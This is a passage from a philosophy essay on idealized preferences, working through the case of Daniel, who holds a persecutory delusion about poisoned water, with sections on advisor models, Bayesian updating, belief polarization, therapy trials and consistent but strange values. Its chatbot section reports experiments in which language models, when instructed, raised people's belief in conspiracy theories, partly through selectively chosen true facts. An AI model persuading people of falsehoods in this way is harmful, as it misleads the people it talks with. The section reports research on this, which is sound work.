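An advisor has to accept some of the actual person's desires, or the advice would suit somebody else. Smith's example is a man who prefers beer to wine and so has no reason to go to a wine bar, however good the wine is. But the advisor shouldn't accept other desires, such as the wish to drink from a glass of petrol.

Tubert distinguishes motivated from unmotivated desires. A motivated desire depends on another desire through reasoning, as when someone wants to catch the number 5 bus because it goes to the beach. The advisor can reject such a desire if the reasoning is bad or relies on a false belief. An unmotivated desire doesn't depend on any other desire, so the advisor has to treat it as part of the person's circumstances.

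Daniel's wish to move is motivated by his wish to be safe. His wish to expose the plot probably began the same way, but it may now be unmotivated. Tubert admits in a note that unmotivated desires can also depend on false beliefs, such as wanting a round square. The advisor takes this desire as given but is unlikely to recommend acting on it, since nobody can satisfy it. Daniel's advisor could treat his campaign similarly, because there is no plot to expose.

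Belief substitution was difficult here because it required specifying what Daniel would have wanted in place of the campaign. An advisor can leave the choice between furniture and rivers until later, because he is advising Daniel while Daniel still wants to expose a plot. For now, he can tell Daniel to keep his job and stop paying the private detective.

But suppose Daniel has come to want his neighbours to suffer for its own sake. Tubert's reason for setting aside the round square doesn't apply, because Daniel could make them suffer. The advisor might still advise against it, since Daniel could go to prison. Without that risk, it's unclear why an advisor who kept all of Daniel's unmotivated desires would object.

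Smith would probably say that a fully rational Daniel would no longer want revenge. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, explains that Smith expands Williams's account of deliberation to include making one's desires systematically justifiable. Smith is optimistic that people would all reach the same desires if they were fully informed and resolved the conflicts among their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) contrasts this with Richard Joyce's view that the desires people end up with depend on the ones they start with. If Joyce is right, a grudge that began with the delusion could persist in an advisor who knows that the neighbours are innocent, much as a sadist might remain cruel after any amount of consistent reasoning.

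### Whether the advisor is still Daniel

The advisor's opinion is supposed to count because he is a better-informed Daniel. But at least two men fit that description, one who never had the delusion and spent those years on a career and a marriage, and one who had it and has recovered. They might give different advice about whether to move, and the definition of an advisor doesn't specify which of them to ask.

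Full information was meant to prevent this kind of disagreement, because the advisor would know what every possible life was like. In papers from the late 1980s and the 1990s, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Sobel doubted whether one person could accurately forecast all the lives open to them (Sobel 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). In Sobel's example, someone who had already experienced many of their possible first kisses could no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone.

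An advisor to someone with a delusion faces a similar problem. To understand Daniel's life, the advisor has to know what it is like to be almost certain that your neighbours are poisoning you, but to advise Daniel well, he has to know that they aren't. He can't believe both at once. He could remember having believed it, but remembering a terror that turned out to be groundless is not much like feeling it.

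It may help to require less than full information of the advisor. Robertson suggests that an advisor might need only the information relevant to the decision. Sobel points out that Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, while David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination. A more modest advisor would be more like Daniel and easier to imagine. He could still tell Daniel that the water is safe, but he might be no better than a kind stranger at judging whether another year of the fear would be bearable.

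More information could also do harm. Jurjako discusses an objection by Regan Reitsma, who imagines the gin drinker thinking so hard about dishonest waiters that he never wants to drink in a bar again. It seems wrong to say that this new aversion determines what he has reason to do. An advisor who learned every way a person could contaminate a water supply might likewise become more anxious about tap water than Daniel is, even though he knew that Daniel's was safe. The idealization would then have amplified the fear without any false belief. Jurjako replies that the advice model doesn't require anyone to go through this process, since the advisor can consider Daniel's desires as they are now. This reply works if we stipulate that the advisor's knowledge doesn't change his desires, but the theory was supposed to let information change what people want.

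It is also unclear why the advisor would care what happens to Daniel, a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Matthew Bedke with emphasising. An advisor who is well, clear-headed and pleased with his own life might feel pity or even contempt for Daniel. He might want Daniel cured whatever the harm, including side effects that he would never have to suffer himself. Knowing many facts would not rule this out, and it is hard to see why contempt from a cleverer version of Daniel should determine what is good for Daniel.

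In Bedke's own solution, the improved self asks what he would want for himself if he were in the actual person's circumstances. Sinclair (2017), in *Reasons Internalism and the Function of Normative Reasons*, calls this the "imaginative projection" account. The improved self has a stake in the result because he imagines taking the pills and living next door to the neighbours. This deals with indifference better than it deals with contempt, since people can be ruthless about their own future too. Some people say they would rather die than become disabled, and a clear-headed Daniel might feel the same about becoming deluded.

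The advisor could also be someone other than Daniel. In Kate Manne's version, as Hyun describes it, the advisor is another human being who is wise, well disposed to the person and good at getting through to them. For Manne, people have a reason to do something only if an ideal conversation with this advisor would leave them at least somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun objects that the conversation could change the person in irrelevant ways. His Mrs. Prideful can't bear to meet anyone more rational than she is. Doing so depresses her so much that she doesn't even want to eat, so by Manne's test she has no reason to have a snack when she is hungry. Daniel might take a stranger's complete knowledge of his kitchen as the best evidence yet that somebody was watching him.

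### An advisor who would leave the delusion alone

Railton's definition doesn't guarantee that an advisor without a delusion would want the actual person to lose theirs. Ayob's man, for example, believes that trees speak to him and feels a communion with nature as a result. His advisor knows that trees don't speak, but also knows how happy the man is, how lonely he might be without the trees, and that some patients become depressed when they recognise their illness. The advisor might reasonably want the man to stay as he is.

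Whether the advisor would want to correct the delusion depends on what the man cares about. If the man wants real communion and would be horrified to find that he had been talking to himself, the advisor shares that desire and so has a reason to want him to know the truth. If the man mainly wants to feel at home in the woods, the advisor has much less reason to interfere.

The advisor's wish here is corrected in the sense used for Daniel's house, because it doesn't depend on any belief that trees speak. But following it would leave the man's delusion unchanged, so a corrected preference about a delusion can be compatible with keeping the delusion.

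The man could not knowingly follow this advice. If somebody told him to keep believing that trees speak because the belief was false but good for him, he would either reject the advice or begin to doubt that trees speak. On Tubert's account, an advisor can't give advice the person can't act on, so the man may have no reason to preserve his delusion. But Railton's theory is about what is good for a person, which need not be something the person can aim at. Keeping the delusion could be good for the man even if only other people could act on that fact, by not arguing with him.

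Daniel's advisor is less likely to want him to keep his delusion, since it frightens Daniel and costs him money. The advisor might hesitate if the campaign were all Daniel had. But he could want the delusion to fade slowly, after Daniel has found friends and something else to do. Belief substitution doesn't allow for this because it removes the belief all at once.

### Why the advisor should be free of delusion

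All of this assumes that the advisor shouldn't share the delusion. Subjectivists, who think that things are good for people because people want them, will find that hard to justify. If wanting something makes it good, they need to explain why we shouldn't go by what Daniel wants now.

David Enoch put this challenge to subjectivists in general in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel summarises before replying. It makes sense to replace the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading somehow *made* it ten o'clock, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Enoch argues that it similarly makes sense to improve people's desires if those desires detect what is independently good. Subjectivists deny that there is anything independent to detect, so they seem to have no reason to improve them.

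Defenders of idealization could reply that theories based on actual desires give absurd answers, such as that it is good for Williams's man to drink the petrol. Enoch thinks a theory needs some rationale besides giving the right answers, because otherwise it looks rigged. Defenders could also point out that people trust their desires more when they know more about what they are choosing. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that people implicitly believe in values that don't depend on their desires. He accepts that his argument leaves room for subjectivists who openly set out to revise ordinary thinking about value.

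Sobel himself answers that idealization gives people an accurate forecast of what they are choosing. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best might vary the order of the flavours and have the person rinse their mouth between them. They need no view about which flavour the person ought to like. They only want the person to respond to the ice cream itself rather than to a lingering taste. Sobel says that a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option.

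This describes Daniel's wish to move well. He rejects living in a poisoned house, but the house he would stay in is safe, so he has not yet responded to the option he actually has. There is an independent truth about the water, which a subjectivist can accept without accepting any independent truths about what is good. The same reasoning excludes any advisor who believes in the plot.

Accuracy doesn't justify requiring the advisor to be sane in every respect, because a delusion can happen to be true. Nor does it count against Daniel's judgment that exposing a real plot would be worth a whole life. A psychiatrist might call a sufficiently extreme value judgment delusional, but a subjectivist who excluded it for that reason would be assuming an independent standard for values, as Enoch suspects.

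Sobel doubts that subjectivists chose full information to rig the results, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Requiring the advisor to be sane would make rigging much easier, because a helper who disliked one of Daniel's wishes could call it a symptom and not attribute it to any advisor.

Enoch also argues that subjectivists start with a reason to favour actual desires. Railton wanted a person's good not to alienate them, and Enoch thinks this points to the desires people really have. Sobel answers that people don't feel alienated by a good they simply didn't know about. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. A child can test that advice by tasting the food, but Daniel could drink the water for a month without harm and decide that the poison was slow. He may still feel alienated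 from the advisor's verdict, even if it follows from his own wish to be safe.

Enoch remained unconvinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The paper starts from the same complaint, that philosophers who base normative facts on people's responses rarely count all the responses people actually have.

Jurjako has recently defended idealization in two other ways. In the first, he grants that people ordinarily think of reasons as objective but revises that view, as some philosophers have done with colours. They say that grass is green because of how it looks to ordinary perceivers in normal light, so someone in odd lighting can still be wrong about its colour. In the second, he denies that ordinary thinking is committed to objective reasons at all, citing surveys of people's views about morality. In either case, he thinks idealization is justified because we need to distinguish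 how a person's reasons seem from how they are.

The comparison with colour explains why Daniel can be wrong about his reasons, but we still need to say what counts as normal light. If "normal" meant "typical of most people", an unusual but harmless love of trees might count as an error. Jurjako relies on a thin idea of rationality, which involves tending to avoid self-defeating patterns of thought, desire and action. By that standard, Daniel's plan to sell a safe house in order to be safe is flawed, but the man who walks in the woods and listens to the trees may be making no mistake if all he wants is to feel at home there.

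## Giving the person evidence and letting them revise

An advisor can know that Daniel's water is safe even if Daniel never agrees. In another kind of idealization, Daniel receives the facts, and his idealized preferences are what he would want after weighing them by his own standards. The result therefore depends on how he interprets the evidence, whereas belief substitution set the probability of poison at 0.001 regardless of his interpretation.

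### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational only if it survives what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person must picture the facts repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. The procedure needs no therapist, and Brandt ruled out anything that might bring in somebody else's values, such as the speaker's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and induced relaxation.

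Brandt was mainly interested in what people want for its own sake, which belief substitution doesn't change. If Daniel came to want his neighbours to suffer, under Brandt's procedure he would picture the innocent people next door day after day, and his wish to hurt them might fade.

But the procedure works only with facts the person accepts. Brandt wanted people to bring them to mind "with full belief". If a friend tells Daniel every morning that the water is safe and Daniel thinks the friend is lying, Daniel isn't undergoing cognitive psychotherapy in Brandt's sense. Somebody has to persuade him first, or else imagine him with a different belief, as Harsanyi did with Ron.

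Even when a person fully believes the facts, a desire may survive for reasons unrelated to its merit. Sennett imagines a fully psychotic adult on whom facts have no effect. All her desires would survive, so all of them would count as rational under Brandt's theory. Brandt could reply that his theory is about people who function normally, but Sennett thinks the difference is one of degree, since a compulsive eater may know the dangers and go on eating. Brandt accepted part of this objection. He granted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing will shift them, and he called those desires rational.

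Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that the theory is circular. Brandt counts information as relevant to a desire only if it affects the desire. If medical articles about liver damage don't affect someone's desire to drink themselves into oblivion, then on this account liver damage is irrelevant to whether the desire is rational. By the same reasoning, if Daniel's grudge were strong enough, his neighbours' innocence would be irrelevant to it.

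A desire can also disappear for a bad reason, as when Reitsma's gin drinker thinks about dishonest waiters until he never wants to drink in a bar again. Sennett points out that drugs and conditioning change desires too, so a desire's disappearance under repeated exposure doesn't show that reason removed it. Piper concludes that Brandt has found a way to separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. That might satisfy a psychiatrist, but Brandt wanted a test that assumed nothing about which desires are good to have.

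### Daniel and the laboratory

How far evidence should change Daniel's mind about the water is a more tractable question, because Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. In its odds form, the rule is:

P(plot | *E*) / P(no plot | *E*) = [P(*E* | plot) / P(*E* | no plot)] × [P(plot) / P(no plot)]

The last term is the odds Daniel gives to the plot before he sees the evidence *E*. He is 95% sure, so he starts at 19 to 1. The middle term, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if there is a plot divided by its probability if there isn't.

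| Evidence | Probability if there is a plot | Probability if there is no plot | Daniel's new odds | Daniel's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result from a laboratory he trusts | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Clean result from a laboratory he thinks any plotters would control | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Reassuring report that he didn't ask for | 0.40 | 0.10 | 76 to 1 | 98.7% |

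A clean result from a trusted laboratory greatly weakens Daniel's belief but doesn't at first change his plans. With the utilities used earlier, he prefers to stay in his house only if the probability of poison is below 30%. He gives up his campaign below 10% and stops buying bottled water below 1%. At 50%, he would still leave the house, campaign and buy bottled water. A clean result from a second, equally trustworthy and independent laboratory would bring him to about 5%, and he would stay in the house and drop the campaign. A third would bring him to about 0.3%, and he would drink from the tap. The same kind of evidence corrects some of his preferences before others, and he gives up the cheapest precaution last.

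If Daniel believes that any plotters would control the laboratory, he expects a clean result either way, so he learns nothing from it.

In the intermediate case, Daniel thinks that if there is a plot, there is an even chance that the plotters control the laboratory. A clean result then has a probability of 0.5 under the plot, so his odds on the plot fall only from 19 to 1 to 10 to 1. But his probability that plotters exist and control the laboratory *rises* from 47.5% to 86%, because a corrupt laboratory is the most likely way for poisoned water to pass the test. Sending more samples there hardly helps, because a corrupt laboratory would clear poisoned water as reliably as an honest one would clear safe water. However many come back clean, his odds never fall below 9.5 to 1. Daniel has followed Bayes' rule throughout, but his wish to move still depends on the delusion, and he now also wants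 to expose the laboratory.

He needs a different kind of evidence. If he picked another laboratory himself and thought the plotters had only a 5% chance of controlling it, one clean result would cut his odds by a factor of ten, to roughly even.

The unsolicited report strengthens Daniel's delusion. He may think a poisoner would be more eager to reassure him than a water company with nothing to hide. If he thinks the report is four times as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't, reading that his water is safe raises his confidence in the plot from 95% to 98.7%.

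Bayes' rule does limit this reasoning, because Daniel can't treat both a report and its absence as signs of a plot. If getting a report would make him more confident, not getting one must make him less confident, and on the table's numbers his odds would fall to about 12.7 to 1. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must match their estimate of their future rational opinion. If Daniel could predict that investigating would make him more confident, he would already be making a mistake by this standard. But Dorst rejects the standard and argues that predictable polarization can be rational.

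### When the same evidence drives people apart

Daniel's doctor might read the unsolicited report and become even more certain that the water is safe. Psychologists call it belief polarization when two people with opposing views see the same evidence and each becomes more confident. Many have treated it as plainly irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when it is rational in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*.

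Two people may agree about how a hypothesis, some data and one further factor, such as who carried out a test, depend on one another, including all the conditional probabilities, and differ only in their starting beliefs. If those starting beliefs can bear on the data only through the hypothesis, both people must revise their belief in the hypothesis in the same direction. If the further factor can also affect the data without going through the hypothesis, they may rationally revise in opposite directions.

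Their example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. Daniel and his doctor could similarly agree that honest officials send reassuring reports when water is safe and that corrupt officials send them when it isn't, but disagree about whether the officials are honest.

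Jern and colleagues also ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities. When the structure allowed divergence, it occurred in about 5% to 12% of trials.

Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, in which people read a story about church leaders covering up evidence against the divinity of Jesus. The more religious participants became more certain of their faith. If they expected the world to challenge true believers, a challenge would count in favour of the belief. Persecutory delusions are well suited to this reasoning, since a man who thinks people are conspiring against him expects them to deny it. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results can't rule out this reasoning, not that Batson's participants used it. Their models also don't easily explain a study of beliefs about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, in which only people with strong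 prior views diverged.

So making Daniel a perfect Bayesian doesn't guarantee that evidence will correct his beliefs. A theorist could also correct his views about laboratories and officials, but telling Daniel both what the evidence is and how to interpret it would go back to replacing his beliefs.

### What happens when patients meet counterevidence

In 1959 the social psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients at Ypsilanti State Hospital in Michigan who each believed that he was Christ. They lived and worked side by side for two years. Rokeach hoped that meeting two rivals would make each man doubt his own claim. He reported in *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti* (1964) that they quarrelled, and that each then found a way to explain away the others' claims. One decided that the other two were not really alive and that machines inside them did the talking. Another explained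 the other two men's claims by pointing out that they were patients in a mental hospital.

None of the three gave up his delusion, though the youngest took a new name and built a more elaborate story around it. Rokeach also deceived the men with letters from invented or impersonated correspondents, and he later apologised for the study. A study of three patients with no comparison group can't establish much. Still, the man who noticed that his rivals were psychiatric patients reasoned quite well about the others, but not about himself.

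Later researchers have measured how people respond to counterevidence on neutral subjects. In a typical task, someone reads a sentence that suggests one interpretation of a scene, then further sentences that make it implausible. People who stick with the first interpretation show a "bias against disconfirmatory evidence". Bell and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis that compared patients with and without schizophrenia on this bias and several others. The differences were small to moderate, and the analysis did not control for general cognitive ability. Such differences seem too small to explain why somebody would believe in a poisoning plot for years. They fit better with the idea that Daniel weighs most evidence much as other people do but distrusts the sources that bear on the plot.

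Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis gives patients evidence more gently. The therapist and patient discuss the delusion, something clinicians once avoided, and look at other explanations. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, describe the results of earlier meta-analyses as consistent but small, with an effect on delusions of about *d* = 0.3. This means that treated patients ended up, on average, about three tenths of a standard deviation better off than the comparison group. Two earlier trials compared CBT with befriending, in which the therapist simply acts as a good friend would, and neither found a difference in symptoms at the end of treatment.

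Freeman and colleagues thought a therapy could work better if it first dealt with what keeps a delusion going, such as worry, poor sleep and low self-confidence. Patients would then enter the situations they feared, without their usual precautions, and learn from experience that they were safe. For example, Daniel might sleep better for some weeks and then drink a glass of tap water.

Researchers tested the Feeling Safe Programme in a trial with 130 patients in England who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60% conviction. Nearly all were taking antipsychotic medication. The researchers randomly assigned 64 patients to the programme and 66 to befriending, and the same psychologists gave both over six months.

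| | Average conviction before | At 6 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling Safe | 87% | 49% | 50% |
| Befriending | 86% | 60% | 59% |

After adjustment, the difference at six months was 10.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 19.8. At twelve months it was 8.4 points and no longer statistically significant. The paper reports the six-month effect as *d* = 0.86, which is the difference divided by the spread of scores at the start. That spread was narrow because participants had to be fairly convinced of their beliefs to join, so the effect looks much larger than ordinary CBT's. Dividing by the spread at six months instead would give an effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

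Perhaps more surprisingly, conviction fell by 26 points among patients in the befriending group, whose therapists mostly talked about everyday topics and never argued. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, since people who join a trial when their conviction is high often score lower later, and the trial had no untreated group. But regular, friendly company may also weaken a delusion, whether or not anyone mentions the evidence.

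It is harder to say what changed in the Feeling Safe patients. Their acceptance that they might be mistaken statistically accounted for 94% of the programme's effect on conviction, but this explains little, because admitting you might be wrong is nearly the same as being less convinced. Only one patient completed the module on improving reasoning, so the trial provides little evidence about therapies that train people to reason more slowly.

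Patients also varied widely around these averages. *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, a reanalysis of the trial, grouped 114 of them by starting conviction and improvement. One group of 29 began at about 98% conviction and changed little, falling to 91% with Feeling Safe and 76% with befriending. Another nine patients began at 91% and fell to 17% with Feeling Safe. Daniel, at 95%, could belong with either. The groups are small and partly defined by outcome, so we can't use them to predict which he would fit, but they suggest that directly testing a delusion may be the wrong way to start with some of the most convinced patients.

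### Chatbots and conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories also have a reputation for resisting evidence, and one explanation is that they meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had used evidence that was too weak or too general. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific reasons they gave. A control group talked to the model about something else. Among people who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

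*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in a summary for the journal's publisher that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second. In the accompanying abstract, they report the same reduction of about 20%, lasting two months.

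Other experiments also find an effect, though often a smaller one. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate theories about COVID-19. Confidence fell by 7 points out of 100 among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and rose by just under a point in the control group (*d* = 0.63). About 12% went from belief to scepticism, compared with fewer than 1% of controls. The drop was nearly twice as large when the researchers told people the chatbot was human, apparently because this made it seem more neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had found that labelling the chatbot as an AI or a human made no meaningful difference for conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their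 own health is at stake.

People seem to be persuaded mostly by the facts. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways and found that the effect survived most of the changes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can still reduce belief when few facts are available. It studied 472 people within days of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 people within days of the assassination of Charlie Kirk. In both cases, participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points (*d* ≈ 0.37) compared with an irrelevant chat, and by nearly as much compared with reading a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied more on open questions and on the case for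 withholding judgment.

The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less likely than controls to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. About a month after the Kirk conversations, participants were no less suspicious than controls about a church shooting in Michigan, though they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

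A chatbot can also make people believe a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom chose a theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when instructed to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when instructed to argue against it. The ordinary version produced similar changes in both directions. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% before the conversation to 99% after it.

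Some differences favoured the truth. Arguing against a theory shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. When a second conversation corrected the model's false statements, belief fell below its starting level, and the participant worried about aircraft ended at 10%. Among later models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief substantially, but GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

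In the experiment most relevant to idealization, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It then raised belief by just 4.6 points when arguing in favour, while still lowering it by 11 when arguing against. The model could raise belief without false claims by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Someone could do the same to Daniel by telling him about real poisonings and the rat poison in his neighbour's shed. What he would want "after seeing the evidence" therefore depends on who chooses the evidence. Asking for all the relevant evidence avoids this in theory, but in practice somebody has to choose. A chatbot that chose evidence in response to what Daniel already believed could strengthen his belief with each reply, a process that researchers have begun to model formally.

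### From conspiracy theories to delusions

None of these chatbot experiments recruited people for having a clinical delusion, and a chatbot would probably help Daniel less for several reasons. The most common topic in the 2024 study was the Kennedy assassination, which, as Ballot and colleagues observe, probably matters little to most people's lives today, whereas Daniel's belief is about his own kitchen. A model would have no public record to draw on, so it would be in much the same position as after the Trump shooting, with open questions and a case for withholding judgment. Daniel may also have experiences, such as a bitter taste, that seem to him like fresh evidence every morning. And if delusions are less sensitive to other people's opinions than ordinary beliefs are, as Bell and colleagues argue, even a persuasive chatbot may have less influence on him.

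The importance of the source probably does carry over. People in the COVID-19 study changed their minds more when they thought the other party was neutral, and the result in the Bayesian example depended on whether Daniel trusted the laboratory. Evidence also seems likely to help more when it answers the person's own reasons. Feeling Safe likewise began by working out with each patient what was keeping the fear going, and it had patients test the danger for themselves. They therefore didn't have to trust a laboratory they might think was corrupt, though such a test can't rule out a slow poison.

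Even if the chatbot results carried over in full, a 20% reduction would take Daniel from 95% to 76%, and he would still want to move, campaign against the neighbours and buy bottled water. The average Feeling Safe patient ended at 49%, and at that level he would still want to move. If he did as well as the nine patients who fell to 17%, he would stay in his house, but by his own figures he would still campaign and drink bottled water.

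## Letting the person reason longer and more consistently

If new evidence doesn't persuade Daniel, an idealizer could try to improve his thinking instead. Daniel would keep his current beliefs and experiences, but he would have as much time as he needs and make no reasoning errors. Yudkowsky includes something like this in his proposal, which considers what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Whether this would help Daniel depends on what counts as an error.

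### Consistency and responsiveness to evidence

Ayob borrows the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's distinction between procedural and epistemic rationality. People are procedurally rational if they can keep their beliefs consistent with one another, and epistemically rational if they base their beliefs on the available evidence and revise them when it changes. A delusion is a standard example of epistemic irrationality because evidence against it has so little effect. But Bermúdez reviewed the research and concluded that someone with delusions can still be procedurally rational. A person with a long-standing delusion can often explain it clearly and give reasons for it, whereas a delirious person may be unable to form a settled view of anything.

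Suppose Daniel is 95% sure that his neighbours are poisoning his water but only 60% sure that they dislike him. He also thinks that people only poison those they dislike. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the poisoning can't be more probable than the dislike it requires. Daniel could make them consistent by lowering his confidence in the poisoning to 60% or by raising his confidence in the dislike to at least 95%. If he starts from whatever he is surest of, he will conclude that the neighbours dislike him and are only pretending to be friendly when they chat with him over the fence.

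Epistemic rationality also requires a proper response to evidence. Daniel presumably said 60% because the neighbours have always been friendly, which is some evidence that they aren't poisoning him. If he responded properly to evidence, he would become less sure of the plot.

### Closely argued delusions

The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers observed a century ago that delusions leave a patient's critical faculties intact. In a passage Ayob quotes, he says these faculties are "put into the service of the delusion". The patient weighs arguments and counter-arguments as a healthy person would, and the resulting system can be "extremely closely argued". Bermúdez similarly describes patients who fit seemingly contradictory facts into the delusion and work out what follows.

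Experiments on logical reasoning fit these observations. Bell and colleagues report that numerous studies found no general difficulty with syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two premises, when they compared people with delusions to others of similar IQ. Researchers had suspected such a difficulty in the 1940s. Poor thinking doesn't usually produce delusions either. Most people who have cognitive difficulties after a brain injury, even quite severe ones, never develop a delusion.

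Better reasoning could also amplify a delusion's influence on what someone does, even if their confidence in it doesn't change. Daniel's campaign had an expected utility of 170, assuming it would succeed if there was a plot to expose. Suppose that his present methods, mostly leaflets and letters to the council, have only a 10% chance of exposing a real plot. The campaign is then worth 0.95 × 0.10 × 200 − 20 = −1. If Daniel thought carefully, he might notice this and give up, though he would be as sure of the plot as ever. But if a year of thought gave him a plan with a 50% chance of success, the campaign would be worth 75, and he would put much more effort into it.

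Careful thought can also count against an elaborate delusion, because every added claim is one more thing that could be false. Suppose Daniel believes that the neighbours can get at his pipes, the police protect them and the laboratory took a bribe. If he gives each claim a 90% chance and treats them as independent, the whole story has a probability of only 73%. To be 95% sure of all of it, he would have to be more than 98% sure of each part. He might respond by doubting the story, or he might decide that the police are merely lazy, which would leave him with a simpler plot that is easier to defend.

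### Perfectly consistent people with strange values

Philosophers have imagined people who make no factual mistakes and whose values are strange but consistent. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard describes an ideally coherent anorexic, who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive. He later added an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer.

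In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays and knows how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to choose the worse pain.

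These cases are awkward for the view that people's reasons come from what they would want after consistent reflection, because it seems to imply that the woman has good reason to starve. Smith hopes that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires, in which case nobody like her could exist.

Sharon Street accepts the awkward conclusion in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that it seems absurd because we picture ordinary human beings, who have many other values that conflict with starving or torturing people. A person without any such conflict would be more like an alien, and it is less surprising that an alien's reasons would differ from ours. We would still have our own reasons to stop Caligula.

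Parfit's man may not be consistent, because he cares about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and just after midnight he would pay to move it back. In his reply to Street, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell credits her with the point that the man's earlier and later selves would be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. Chappell thinks that such a deep change of preference complicates the example, so he proposes a different reading of it. If we required consistency over time, the man would have to change, but he could either start caring about Tuesday's pain in advance or stop caring about it when Tuesday comes.

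Another reply is that scientific theories are worse, other things being equal, if they need arbitrary exceptions, and perhaps the same is true of values. This would count against indifference to Tuesdays, but less clearly against Caligula, whose single aim is very simple. It wouldn't count against Daniel's campaign, since wanting to expose poisoners isn't arbitrary.

Daniel differs from these characters because his trouble starts with a false belief, so someone who agrees with Street can still say he has no reason to move house. The examples matter more for wishes that might outlast the belief, such as a wish for the neighbours to suffer. If Daniel has always thought of himself as kind, he may notice the conflict and drop the grudge. But if years of isolation have left him caring about little else, he could remove the conflict by giving up on kindness. Street's point about human beings suggests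 the first outcome is more likely, since most people have plenty of values that a grudge would conflict with. Becoming more consistent is less likely to remove the grudge in someone whose delusion has crowded those values out.

### Intelligence and insight

If general reasoning ability protected people from the effects of delusions, patients who do well on cognitive tests should be better at recognising that they are ill. *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia* (Chen and Gao, 2026) compares three meta-analyses of this relationship, each larger than the last.

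| Studies | Correlation between cognitive performance and insight |
|---|---|
| 35 | 0.17 overall, and 0.23 for a card-sorting test of mental flexibility |
| 72 | 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the ability |
| 123 | 0.04 to 0.13, depending on the ability |

The last of these is *Relationship of poor insight to neurocognition, social cognition, and psychiatric symptoms* (2020), which covers 14,932 patients. Even at its highest figure, 0.13, differences in ability account for less than 2% of the differences in insight. Poor insight was more closely related to the severity of delusions and hallucinations (0.28) and to difficulty working out what other people are thinking (0.23). That difficulty may matter more for someone like Daniel, whose belief is about his neighbours' intentions.

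These correlations compare different patients, so they can't show what would happen if one patient became a much better thinker. But they give little reason to expect that he would recognize his delusion.

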